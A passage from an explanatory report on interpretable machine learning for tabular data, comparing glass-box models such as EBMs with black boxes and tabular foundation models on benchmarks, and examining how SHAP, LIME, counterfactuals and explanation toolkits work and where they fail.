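Billa and colleagues used many more datasets, 216 in total, but compared interpretable methods only with one another. Their study can show which glass box to choose, but not how much less accurate it is than a black box. They tested 16 methods: nine for regression, which predicts a quantity such as a price, and seven for classification, here between two outcomes such as default and repayment. A method that handled both tasks is counted twice.

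In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, a penalised polynomial formula and a GAM built from neural networks formed a second group, ahead of ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbours. EBMs led symbolic regression only narrowly, and a test on the raw scores found no significant difference between the two. The top three kept their places in a harder test, where the models were trained without a quarter of the range of outcomes and then tested on that quarter.

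In classification, the EBM did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes did badly, but the rest had no stable order. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which method would win from properties of each dataset, such as its size, its noise and how close it was to linear. This worked for regression but failed almost completely for classification. A team that has to predict defaults therefore can't pick the right glass-box model in advance and will have to try several.

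Among the small models, GOSDT had the largest penalty for interpretability. Its trees were almost as accurate as those from the ordinary algorithm but took roughly 100 times as long to train. The extra time may not matter for a model that a bank rebuilds once a year, but it would matter more for one retrained every night.

### The current standings

The broadest comparison of glass boxes with black boxes is now *TabArena*, a public leaderboard. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51. They discarded duplicates, tables made from images, datasets with leaks or licence problems, and those unsuited to a random split into training and test data. The remaining tables have between 500 and 250,000 training rows.

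The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A "game" is a comparison of two models on one dataset, and the model with the lower error wins. Erickson and colleagues fix the rating of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings at 1,000. If model A is d points above model B, A should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their games. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate.

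Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, the technical report on a new tabular foundation model, print the full standings of 99 entries as of October 2026. These are some of them:

| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,359 | 17.8% |
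| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

"Tuned" means the benchmark tried 200 random settings as well as the default. "Ensembled" means it then averaged the predictions of several good versions. CatBoost is 146 points above the EBM, so it should win on 70% of datasets. TabPFN-3.5 is 605 points above and should win on 97%.

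Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a 97% win rate doesn't show how much better a model is. A model that was only slightly better on every dataset would still get a very high rating. The improvability column measures the size of the differences. For each dataset, it takes the gap between a model's error and the lowest error any entry achieved, as a percentage of the model's own error, and averages these percentages. The EBM's 20.6% means that the best model for each dataset had, on average, about a fifth less error than the EBM.

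If the EBM's error is 100, these figures put the best at roughly 79, Kumo-Tabular at 83, TabPFN-3.5 at 86, CatBoost at 95 and the tuned linear model at 121. These numbers are approximate because averages of percentages don't convert exactly. For yes-or-no outcomes, error here is the share of pairs of cases ranked in the wrong order, such as a defaulter placed above a reliable payer. If an EBM got 20 pairs in 100 wrong, CatBoost would get about 19 wrong and TabPFN-3.5 about 17.

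The EBM's 45-point lead over XGBoost is too small to mean much, since the error bars overlap, and the comparison favors the EBM because only the EBM was tuned. With both tuned and ensembled, XGBoost is 105 points ahead. The EBM's rating also slightly overstates how well glass-box models perform, because an average of several EBMs is not always a GAM. It is still a GAM when the models predict a quantity such as a price, because the curves can be averaged, but for yes-or-no outcomes the average of the models' probabilities is no longer additive on the log-odds scale. A single tuned EBM scores 1,220, and one with default settings scores 1,192.

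The tuned and ensembled EBM also compares better in classification than in regression, which the overall rating doesn't show. It beats default XGBoost by 77 points on the 38 classification datasets but trails it by 62 on the 13 regression datasets. Its error disadvantage against CatBoost is roughly 4% in classification and 7% in regression. As in Billa and colleagues' results, the choice of model matters more in regression.

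Rudin's defenders could fairly object to this comparison. Erickson and colleagues tested every model on fixed datasets, with no new features built for the task, and they say that feature engineering could change the ranking. Rudin considers this setting unrepresentative because a team can't use a readable model to find faults and fix them. The ranking therefore measures the accuracy a team gives up if it trains a model once and makes no improvements based on what it learns.

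### How foundation models reopened the gap

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that neural networks generally had no advantage on tabular data, and that even logistic regression was often hard to beat. The claim about neural networks is now badly out of date, and the one about logistic regression doesn't hold on average in the current standings, where the EBM should beat a tuned linear model on 85% of datasets.

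Boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and EBMs learn from one dataset at a time. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train in advance, usually on made-up tables. To make a table for TabAbax, software draws a random diagram of causes and effects and passes random numbers through it. It then picks some points in the diagram as features and one as the outcome, and hides the outcome in some rows. The network learns to fill in the hidden values. The first stage of training alone uses about 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each.

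A lender gives the finished model its past applications with their outcomes, and a new application. The network returns a prediction without any training on the lender's data, because its earlier training on so many tables has in effect taught it how features and outcomes tend to be related. But each prediction depends on all the past applications at once, through 29 million weights in TabAbax and 220 million in TabPFN-3.5, and no row or curve shows how the model reached it.

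These models improved quickly. In mid-2025, Erickson and colleagues found that they led on small datasets, but the strongest, TabPFNv2, could handle only 10,000 training rows. In the October 2026 standings, TabPFNv2 has 1,246 points with default settings, slightly fewer than the EBM. Its successor, TabPFN-3.5, accepts a million rows and is about 600 points ahead. Foundation models from several organisations now take the first 19 places, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) states that foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs sells the model, and one of TabArena's founders is affiliated with the company, but the standings support the claim.

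Kruschel and colleagues posted their paper in September 2024, before any of the current leading models existed. Their conclusion still looks reasonable for the models of that time, since a tuned EBM trails CatBoost by only about 5% in error. It trails TabPFN-3.5 by about 14%, so choosing a glass-box model now gives up more accuracy because the best alternative has improved.

The gap may be smaller in production. TabArena's random splits draw training and test rows from the same period and population, whereas a lender trains its model on old loans and uses it to score new ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tests on later records and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 should beat a tuned and ensembled LightGBM, another boosted-tree package, on 93% of TabArena's datasets but only 79% of BeyondArena's. Prior Labs reports that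 tuned conventional neural networks still do best on later records, new groups and large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the strongest rivals on later records and new groups when large tables are excluded. The published BeyondArena standings don't include an EBM, so they don't measure how far a glass box trails there.

The foundation models' advantage may also shrink on noisy data. TabAbax's developers discard any synthetic table in which the features barely predict the outcome, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this may hurt the model on real data with a weak signal, which they say describes many real datasets. The Rashomon argument is strongest on the same kind of data, where a simple model comes closest to the best.

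A company may rule out a model because of its licence before comparing its accuracy with that of others. Anyone may download and test TabPFN-3.5's weights, but using its predictions in production, or even to inform a company's internal commercial decisions, requires a paid licence.

### Images, audio and free text

These comparisons don't carry over to images. A curve for each column of a table is meaningful because each column means something on its own, but a single pixel means almost nothing. Moving a dog slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values, so a GAM with one curve per pixel would treat the result as a very different input, even though the dog is the same. Sparsity doesn't help either because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, nobody would call an image model interpretable just because it looked at only a few pixels.

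Neural networks are clearly more accurate on such data because they build up their own features, from edges to shapes to objects. Rudin and colleagues argue that some networks can become more interpretable without losing accuracy, for instance by classifying an image by how closely it resembles parts of training images. A reader can see which examples such a model used, but the network still computes resemblance through many layers of arithmetic, so it is less readable than a scorecard. Even this limited readability is hard to achieve in language models.

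Many business tables fall in between, with a column for a job title or a case worker's notes. A common solution is to have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers. Prior Labs reports tests on tables with text and images in which models that couldn't read text got 30 such numbers in its place. An EBM could produce a curve for each number, but nobody could say what any of the numbers meant. A team that wants a glass box first has to extract meaningful columns from the text, such as whether the notes mention a job loss, and loses any information it doesn't extract.

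### What a small gain is worth

Whether 5% or 14% less error matters depends on the decisions the model makes. Suppose a lender grants 10,000 loans a year, 500 borrowers default, and each default costs $8,000. If a better model reduced defaults by 5% with the same number of loans, the lender would save $200,000 a year; a 14% reduction would save $560,000. Either sum could pay for a licence and extra work on validation and explanations. A credit union with 300 loans and 15 defaults would save only about $17,000 a year from the larger reduction, which probably wouldn't cover those expenses.

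These figures are based on the assumption that defaults fall in proportion to benchmark error, which may not be true. The benchmark counts a ranking error the same wherever it occurs, but a lender deciding whom to approve uses the ranking only to see who falls above or below a cutoff. If the lender accepts the safest 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, a model that just ranks those 7,000 more accurately will do better on the benchmark but approve the same people. The improvement makes the lender money only if it leads to better approval decisions, or if the lender also uses the scores to set interest rates.

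Easy cases can make a score even less informative. Rudin and colleagues describe a model for choosing embryos in fertility treatment whose reported accuracy was inflated because the test sample included many obvious cases. If two thirds of the comparisons are obvious and the model gets those right but guesses on the rest, it still ranks 83% of pairs correctly but is useless for the choices doctors find difficult.

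In medicine, a small gain can matter a lot. If a hospital system screens 100,000 people and 1,000 of them are ill, a model that catches 81% of the ill patients instead of 80% finds ten more. But a black box that scores one point higher on last year's records may do so because of a pattern that won't last, like the suspected treatment delays in the sepsis data, and it has no curve on which a physician could spot the pattern and remove it.

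A team can measure the gap on its own data. Rudin, who opposes black boxes as the final choice in high-stakes work, still recommends training one to learn what accuracy is possible. A lender can fit an EBM and a strong black box to the same past loans, score a later year's loans with both, and look at the applicants on whom the models disagree. If there are only a few dozen, and those only the EBM would accept default about as often as those only the black box would accept, the lender gives up almost nothing by choosing the EBM.

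## What do explanations of black-box models compute, and can they be trusted?

A lender that chooses a black-box model for its accuracy still has to explain its decisions, but it has no table or curve to consult. Most post-hoc explanation methods run the model on altered data and summarise how its predictions change. Methods differ in what they alter and how they summarise the results, so two methods can both work as designed and still produce different explanations for the same loan refusal.

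### Shuffled columns and average curves

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. The analyst shuffles that column of the test data, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and reruns the model. *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides that credits the idea to Breiman, gives a formula that amounts to

importance = average error over several shuffles − error on the original data

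When Bücker and colleagues shuffled the external risk estimate, the model's performance fell by about three percentage points. Shuffling can understate the importance of a feature that has a near-duplicate. If a model relies on both credit use and the number of cards near their limit, it still has one when the other is shuffled, so both can look unimportant.

Boosted-tree packages also compute importance scores, which count how often the trees split on a feature or add up how much those splits reduce the error. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed that both scores can fall when a model is changed to rely more on the feature. Permutation importance doesn't have this fault.

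A partial dependence plot shows how predictions change on average with one feature. To find the height of the curve at a credit use of 25%, the analyst sets everyone's credit use to 25%, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this at other values gives a curve that looks like one from an EBM. But the EBM's curve is part of the model's calculation, while this one is an average over people whose predictions may change in different ways. If heavy credit use raised predicted risk by ten points for half the applicants and lowered it by ten for the rest, the plot would be flat. Dankers, Kronseder and Wagner's *Introduction to Feature Importance* describes a plot that avoids this by drawing a separate line for each person.

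### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that only has to match the black box on similar inputs. To explain an applicant's refusal, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, runs the black box on each, and weights each copy by how close it is to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation.

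The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f is the black box, g is the linear model and π(z) is the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real case and σ is a chosen width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

The width determines what counts as "nearby", so changing it can change the explanation. Suppose the predicted risk rises until credit use reaches 60% and is flat after that. For an applicant at 70%, a narrow width gives credit use a coefficient near zero, while a wide one includes the rising part and gives a positive coefficient. Both coefficients describe the model correctly, but over different ranges of credit use.

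### Sharing out a prediction

SHAP starts from the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person, and divides that gap among the features. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for splitting a payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is feature i's share and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every group S of the other features. The payoff v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have this person's values and the rest are unknown. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which the members of S come first and feature i comes next. So φᵢ is the average change in v when feature i is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time.

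Suppose a model predicts default from two features, A and B. The prediction is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.20 with A alone, 0.16 with B alone and 0.40 with both.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The two shares add up to 0.30, the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.40. Together the features raise the prediction by 0.14 more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.10 and 0.06. The rule splits this interaction equally, adding 0.07 to each feature's share.

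In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method SHAP and gave the main argument for it. They pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley's shares have three properties at once: they add up to the prediction, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature has more effect.

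An example from Lundberg and colleagues shows why averaging matters for the last of these. A model gives a patient 80 points for having both a fever and a cough, plus 10 points for any cough. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 25. In a tree that tests for cough first, the average rises to 50 for patients with a cough, and the score reaches 90 for those who also have a fever. An older method that follows only the tree's order credits the cough with 25 points and the fever with 40, although the cough matters more. Averaging over both orders gives the cough 35 and the fever 30.

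For an EBM without pair terms, SHAP returns the model's own contributions, such as the +0.9 for credit use, because each feature changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever order the features are added in.

### Why exact values are costly, and how TreeSHAP gets them

The formula needs v(S) for every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature. The 23 features in the FICO data form 8.4 million groups. If the software fills in the unknown features from 100 other applicants, explaining one refusal takes about 840 million runs of the model.

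Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee designed for any kind of model, samples some of the groups of features and fits a weighted linear model to the results. It is a version of LIME that replaces LIME's rule-of-thumb settings with derived ones, including weights that make the linear model's coefficients equal the Shapley values. Because Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the groups, the values it produces are estimates.

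TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for tree models by using the trees' structure. In Bücker and colleagues' XGBoost model, reaching any one leaf depends on at most five tests, so at most five of the 23 features affect whether a record gets there. The algorithm goes down each tree once. At every branch, it tracks the proportion of all feature groups that would arrive there, with a separate count for each group size because the formula weights sizes differently. If a test involves an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. At each leaf, it uses these counts to calculate how much to credit each feature on the path. The model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its values from the individual trees.

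The work per leaf then grows with the square of the tree's depth (25 here) instead of the number of groups (8.4 million). Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the work further, so that it grows with the depth instead of its square.

### Compared with whom?

A SHAP value measures a feature's effect on a prediction relative to a set of reference cases, called the background data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. Suppose each percentage point of credit use adds 0.02 to the log-odds of default, and an applicant uses 70%. If applicants use 35% on average, the SHAP value for credit use is +0.70, which counts against the applicant. If the lender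 compares the applicant only with other refused applicants, who use 80% on average, the SHAP value is −0.20, so credit use counts in the applicant's favour even though the model and the applicant are the same.

*Shapley Values*, a textbook chapter, uses a penguin example to show that an explanation depends on the comparison group. A model gives a male Adelie penguin a 21% chance of being female, compared with 51% for the average penguin in the data. When the penguin is compared with penguins of every species, its bill length contributes most towards female, although most features point towards male. When it is compared only with other Adelies, its weight is the reason for the low figure. Neither explanation is wrong, but a reader who sees "credit use: +0.70" from a lender needs to know which comparison group it used.

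### The smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a refused application that would have led to approval. Suppose the lender with the scorecard approves anyone with at least 365 points. The applicant with 348 points could reach 369 by cutting credit use from 70% to 25%. With a black box, the software searches for such a change by trying altered applications until one is approved.

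To define "smallest", someone has to decide whether 45 percentage points of credit use is a bigger change than 20 months of credit history. They also have to decide whether to suggest a longer history at all, since applicants can't lengthen it quickly. Many changes may be equally small, and the lender usually reports only a few of them.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in the magazine of the computing society ACM, gives a formal definition of contrastive explanation that doesn't measure distance. It defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values, where "minimal" means that no feature can be left out. The article pairs this with a minimal set of features whose current values are enough to guarantee the prediction.

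Counterfactuals have an advantage over the other methods because anyone with access to the model can check one by running the model on the changed input. The check shows only whether the model's decision changes. Lipton's borrowers could change that decision by raising their credit limits, without becoming any more likely to repay.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that an explanation used alongside a black-box model must be an imperfect copy of it, since a perfect copwould replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin argues that if nobody can tell which cases are wrong, nobody can trust the explanation for any of them, or the black box either.

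Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they ask only that LIME be right in the neighbourhood of one case. They also note that the software can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies of that case and show the user the result. This weakens Rudin's objection, since a team can then discard explanations that fit badly, but a good fit still means little if the copies are unlike any real applicant.

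How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A rough explanation is enough for this kind of debugging, because once it identifies a suspicious word, anyone with the data can confirm the problem by counting. A refused applicant cannot check an explanation this way, so an error in it matters much more.

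Rudin's argument doesn't strictly apply to SHAP values, because they can be exactly right about the quantity they measure. But they leave out most of the model. In the two-feature example, A received 0.17 and B received 0.13. A different model that predicts 0.27 with A alone and 0.23 with B alone gives the same SHAP values. If the applicant could remove the effect of B, the prediction would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 in the first model and to 0.27 in the second, and the SHAP values don't show which model applies. Rudin suggests the terms "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which describe such outputs better than "explanations" does.

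Explanations also depend on the good faith of whoever produces them, because people can manipulate them to give a false picture of a model.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

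The researchers then measured the disagreement by applying six methods to models of four datasets and comparing how they ranked the features. Two of the methods were LIME and Kernel SHAP. The other four used gradients, which measure how fast a neural network's output changes as an input changes. On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data with 20 features, and it was at least as bad for a neural network as for logistic regression.

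The pairs scored higher on a simpler measure, the overlap between their top five features. But high overlap is likely here even by chance, since two random picks of five features out of seven share 71% on average. Practitioners had no agreed way to settle the conflicts. In 86% of answers to a follow-up survey, they either fell back on a habit, such as a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

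Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that most of these conflicts arise because the methods compute different quantities, not because of anything in the model. In one of their examples, two methods give different but correct answers about the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. The output is 0.993 higher at x = 1 than at x = 0, so a method that compares the case with that baseline gives x nearly all the credit. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient method gives x almost none.

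When two explanation methods conflict, an analyst can first check that both explain the same output, such as a probability or a log-odds score, and use the same features. The next step is to compare the background data and how each method treats absent features, then rerun both with more samples to see how much of the difference is noise. A difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

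Krishna and colleagues' results give this reply mixed support. When LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same image patches, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but when they scored the same words in news articles, they disagreed severely. The reply also leaves the user to choose a baseline. The data scientist with the bankruptcy case wanted to know why the model refused a loan, and that question doesn't specify one.

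*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train the model itself so that explanation methods agree more closely. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging checks, a modest claim that is easier to defend. Closer agreement makes the tools less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Run it again

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same applicant can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME, and it still appears in tests from 2026. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME's faithfulness scores varied more than those of Kernel SHAP or of removing features. Scores also tended to be lower, especially for LIME, on cases that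 the models got wrong, which are often the cases a team most wants to understand. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP's rankings are easier to tell apart from noise.

A stable explanation can still be sensitive to choices that seem harmless. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) tested what happens when an analyst groups a feature such as age into bins. A model trained on binned data ranked 91.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% for the original, but SHAP's attributions changed nearly three times as much as LIME's. This doesn't mean LIME is more stable. When the study binned only the inputs to an existing model, most of LIME's changes were smaller than its own background noise, while SHAP's exceeded its noise. The usual measure of how well an explanation fits the model barely changed, so it would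 not have revealed the change in attributions.

Repeatability is also different from faithfulness, and SHAP is not clearly more faithful than LIME. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports tests of both methods on groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. On a score where random attributions get about 0, SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for California house prices. For wine quality, with 11 correlated chemical measurements, they fell to 0.29 and 0.31. Both methods therefore capture some real information about the models, but their rankings of the wine features are far from reliable. Even these scores may be too high for some methods, because the tabular evaluation warns that a metric can inflate a method's result when it perturbs inputs in much the same way as that method.

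Correlated features cause instability that more computing can't remove. Suppose a lender trains two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on credit use and the other on cards near their limit. A faithful ranking puts credit use above cards near their limit for the first model and below it for the second, a stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking has no ties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can meet all three conditions when near-equal models like these exist. The lender can choose which condition to drop. If it reports the two features as tied, it gives up completeness, and readers learn that the data can't separate them.

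### Applicants who could not exist

Shuffling, averaging and filling in unknown features all combine values from different people. Suppose the data include the age of each applicant's oldest account and the average age of their accounts. Shuffling one column can produce an impossible applicant, whose oldest account is two years old but whose accounts are nine years old on average. The model still returns a prediction, but no such case appeared in its training data, so the prediction depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. The explanation is calculated partly from predictions like this one.

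Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids such combinations in principle, because it fills in the unknown features using only values that are plausible given the known ones. Those values are hard to estimate, so their practical approximations often assume that the features are independent. Later researchers have built estimates that account for correlations, for example by using a second model to generate realistic records. Sarpong and Commey point out that somebody then has to validate that model too.

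Filling in only plausible values also changes what the result means. Suppose a model depends only on credit use, and another column in the data always moves with it. The prediction is 0.40 for this applicant and 0.10 on average. If the software fills in values from random applicants, credit use gets the full 0.30 and the other column gets nothing, which correctly reflects what the model uses. If it fills in only plausible values, either column reveals the other, so either one alone raises the prediction to 0.40. Each then gets 0.15, which gives half the credit to a column the model never uses. That could mislead people in the way Rudin thinks ProPublica's model of COMPAS did with race.

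Sarpong and Commey recommend the random version of TreeSHAP as the default for tables, with the plausible version as a supplement when two columns are inherently linked. *Shapley Values* suggests instead moving correlated features together and giving the group one shared value. That is probably the easiest option to defend for a pair like oldest and average account age, and a reader loses little from the grouping.

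### Credit for features that don't matter

Some researchers object to SHAP even when features are independent and the calculation is exact. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model small enough to print in full:

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the prediction is 1. Feature 1 alone determines this prediction, since changing feature 2 makes no difference while feature 1 stays at 1. The average of the four cells is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 gives an average of 1, fixing feature 2 gives 1.25, and fixing both gives 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0.25, and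 it gets all the credit for a prediction it did not affect.

SHAP can misrank the features behind a prediction because its scores also depend on what the model predicts for unrelated cases. *Explainability is Not a Game* shows this with an invented college that predicts how many activities a student takes up. In both versions of the college's model, the prediction for an honours student studying science depends only on the honours status. The versions differ only in their predictions for arts students without honours, yet for the science student SHAP ranks honours first in one version and last in the other.

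*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that such faults exist in classifiers, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the finding to models that predict quantities. In the extreme case, every feature that matters gets a score of zero and every feature that doesn't gets a nonzero score. This never happens among functions of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output, so it seems to need a slightly more complex model. Milder faults are more common, and *Explainability is Not a Game* reports that they also occur in practical decision trees.

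The zero is mathematically correct, because feature 1 pushes the prediction up in one order and down in the other, and the two effects average to zero. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the prediction from the average, while Létoffé and colleagues ask what guarantees the prediction. But a loan officer who sees a zero will conclude that the feature didn't matter, even though in this example it was the only feature that could have changed the result.

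The critics trace the fault to the payoff that SHAP feeds into Shapley's rule, which is the average prediction, and not to the rule itself (*The Explanation Game*, 2025). They propose using a logical payoff instead, such as one that is 1 if fixing a group of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the small model, this payoff depends only on whether feature 1 is fixed, so feature 1 gets all the credit and feature 2 none.

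The repair requires a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that, for some simple kinds of classifier, even deciding whether a feature matters at all in this sense is computationally very hard. No method that always gives irrelevant features a score of zero can be fast for these classifiers unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. TreeSHAP is therefore fast partly because it solves an easier problem.

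### Asking the model directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the prediction. The same is true of any other method whose attributions add up to the prediction and combine linearly across models. In a model with one feature, for example, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, which is the same whether the prediction is rising or falling at that point.

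Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether lower credit use would have led to approval, a lender can score the application with credit use set to 65%, 60%, 55% and so on. This takes a few dozen runs and requires no theory of fair division. The lender still has to choose realistic changes. Someone who pays down a card also lowers the number of cards near their limit, so changing only one of the two figures may describe an applicant who could not exist.

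## What can a team learn from the toolkits before release?

Before releasing a model, a team has to check every feature and thousands of predictions, which is too much to do by hand. Open-source toolkits supply code for most of this work. Some train glass-box models, some explain black boxes, and several search for groups of cases on which a model does badly.

### Ten toolkits compared

The table gives the newest releases listed on the projects' own pages or on package indexes such as PyPI. The active projects may have released newer versions since.

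| Toolkit | Models it handles | Main methods | Licence | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretML | Its own glass-box models; any black box | EBMs, linear models, trees; SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, Morris sensitivity | MIT | 0.7.7, March 2026 |
| SHAP | Any model, with a fast version for trees | SHAP values and plots | MIT | 0.52.0, May 2026 |
| Captum | Neural networks built in PyTorch | Gradient-based attributions, concept tests, influential training examples | BSD | 0.9.0, April 2026 |
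| AI Explainability 360 | Models of tables, text, images and time series | Rule models, LIME, SHAP, contrastive explanations, prototypes | Apache 2.0 | 0.3.0, undated |
| Alibi Explain | Classification and regression on tables, text and images | Counterfactuals, partial dependence, prototypes, similar training cases | Business Source License 1.1 | 0.9.6, April 2024 |
| DALEX | Any predictive model, in Python or R | Explanations of models and single predictions, fairness checks, dashboards | GPL 3.0 | Python 1.8.0, January 2026; R 2.5.4 |
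| imodels | Its own glass-box models | Rule lists, small trees, point scores, GAMs | MIT | 3.0.4, about October 2026 |
| PiML | Its own glass-box models; any black box for regression or yes-or-no outcomes | EBMs and other GAMs, SHAP, LIME, tests for weak spots and robustness | Apache 2.0 | 0.6.0.post2, March 2024 |
| Responsible AI Toolbox (Microsoft) | Models from common Python frameworks | Error analysis, fairness, explanations, counterfactuals, causal analysis | MIT | 0.36.0, undated |
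| Learning Interpretability Tool (Google) | Models of text, images and tables | Salience maps, edited examples, slicing, side-by-side comparison | Apache 2.0 | 1.3.1, December 2024 |

Morris sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see which ones affect the output. A prototype is a typical case from the data. A salience map highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to the output.

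The PiML project has ended. Its page, SelfExplainML's *PiML Toolbox*, opens with a farewell dated March 30, 2025, in which Agus Sudjianto, one of the developers, directs users to a successor, MoDeVa. MoDeVa was at version 2.1.0 by July 2026, according to PyPI (2026).

Four other projects look dormant or close to it. The December 2025 listing *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox* shows 93 open issues for Microsoft's toolbox and no code changes since February 2025. Ecosyste.ms shows the last code change to AI Explainability 360 in July 2024, but that record dates from October 2024, so work may have resumed. Alibi Explain's developers were still changing its code in September 2025, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of alibi* (2024) shows no release after April 2024. PAIR-code's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still describes Google's tool as "under active development by a small team", although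 its last release is almost two years old.

The other five all had releases in 2026, but imodels depends heavily on one person. The most active contributor made about 89% of the project's 281 code changes in the past year, judging by figures from Ecosyste.ms.

Maintenance matters because a bug in an explanation tool usually produces a plausible number rather than a crash. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a March 2025 fix for tree models built with newer versions of scikit-learn, which had been getting incorrect SHAP values when data were missing. Version 0.52.0 fixed a bug in the GPU version of TreeSHAP, which could send a missing value down a different branch from the one XGBoost used. Anyone who installs LIT gets neither fix, because Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) requires a SHAP version older than 0.46.0. A team also can't run all of AI Explainability 360's methods in one installation,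 because PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists the SHAP and contrastive methods for Python 3.6 and most of the others for Python 3.10.

Licences can also rule out a tool. Since January 2024, Alibi Explain has been free only for non-production use, with an exception for some educational institutions, according to the *Licensing FAQs* from Seldon, the company behind it. A lender that wanted to use it to explain live decisions would need different licence terms from Seldon.

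### A baseline beside the black box

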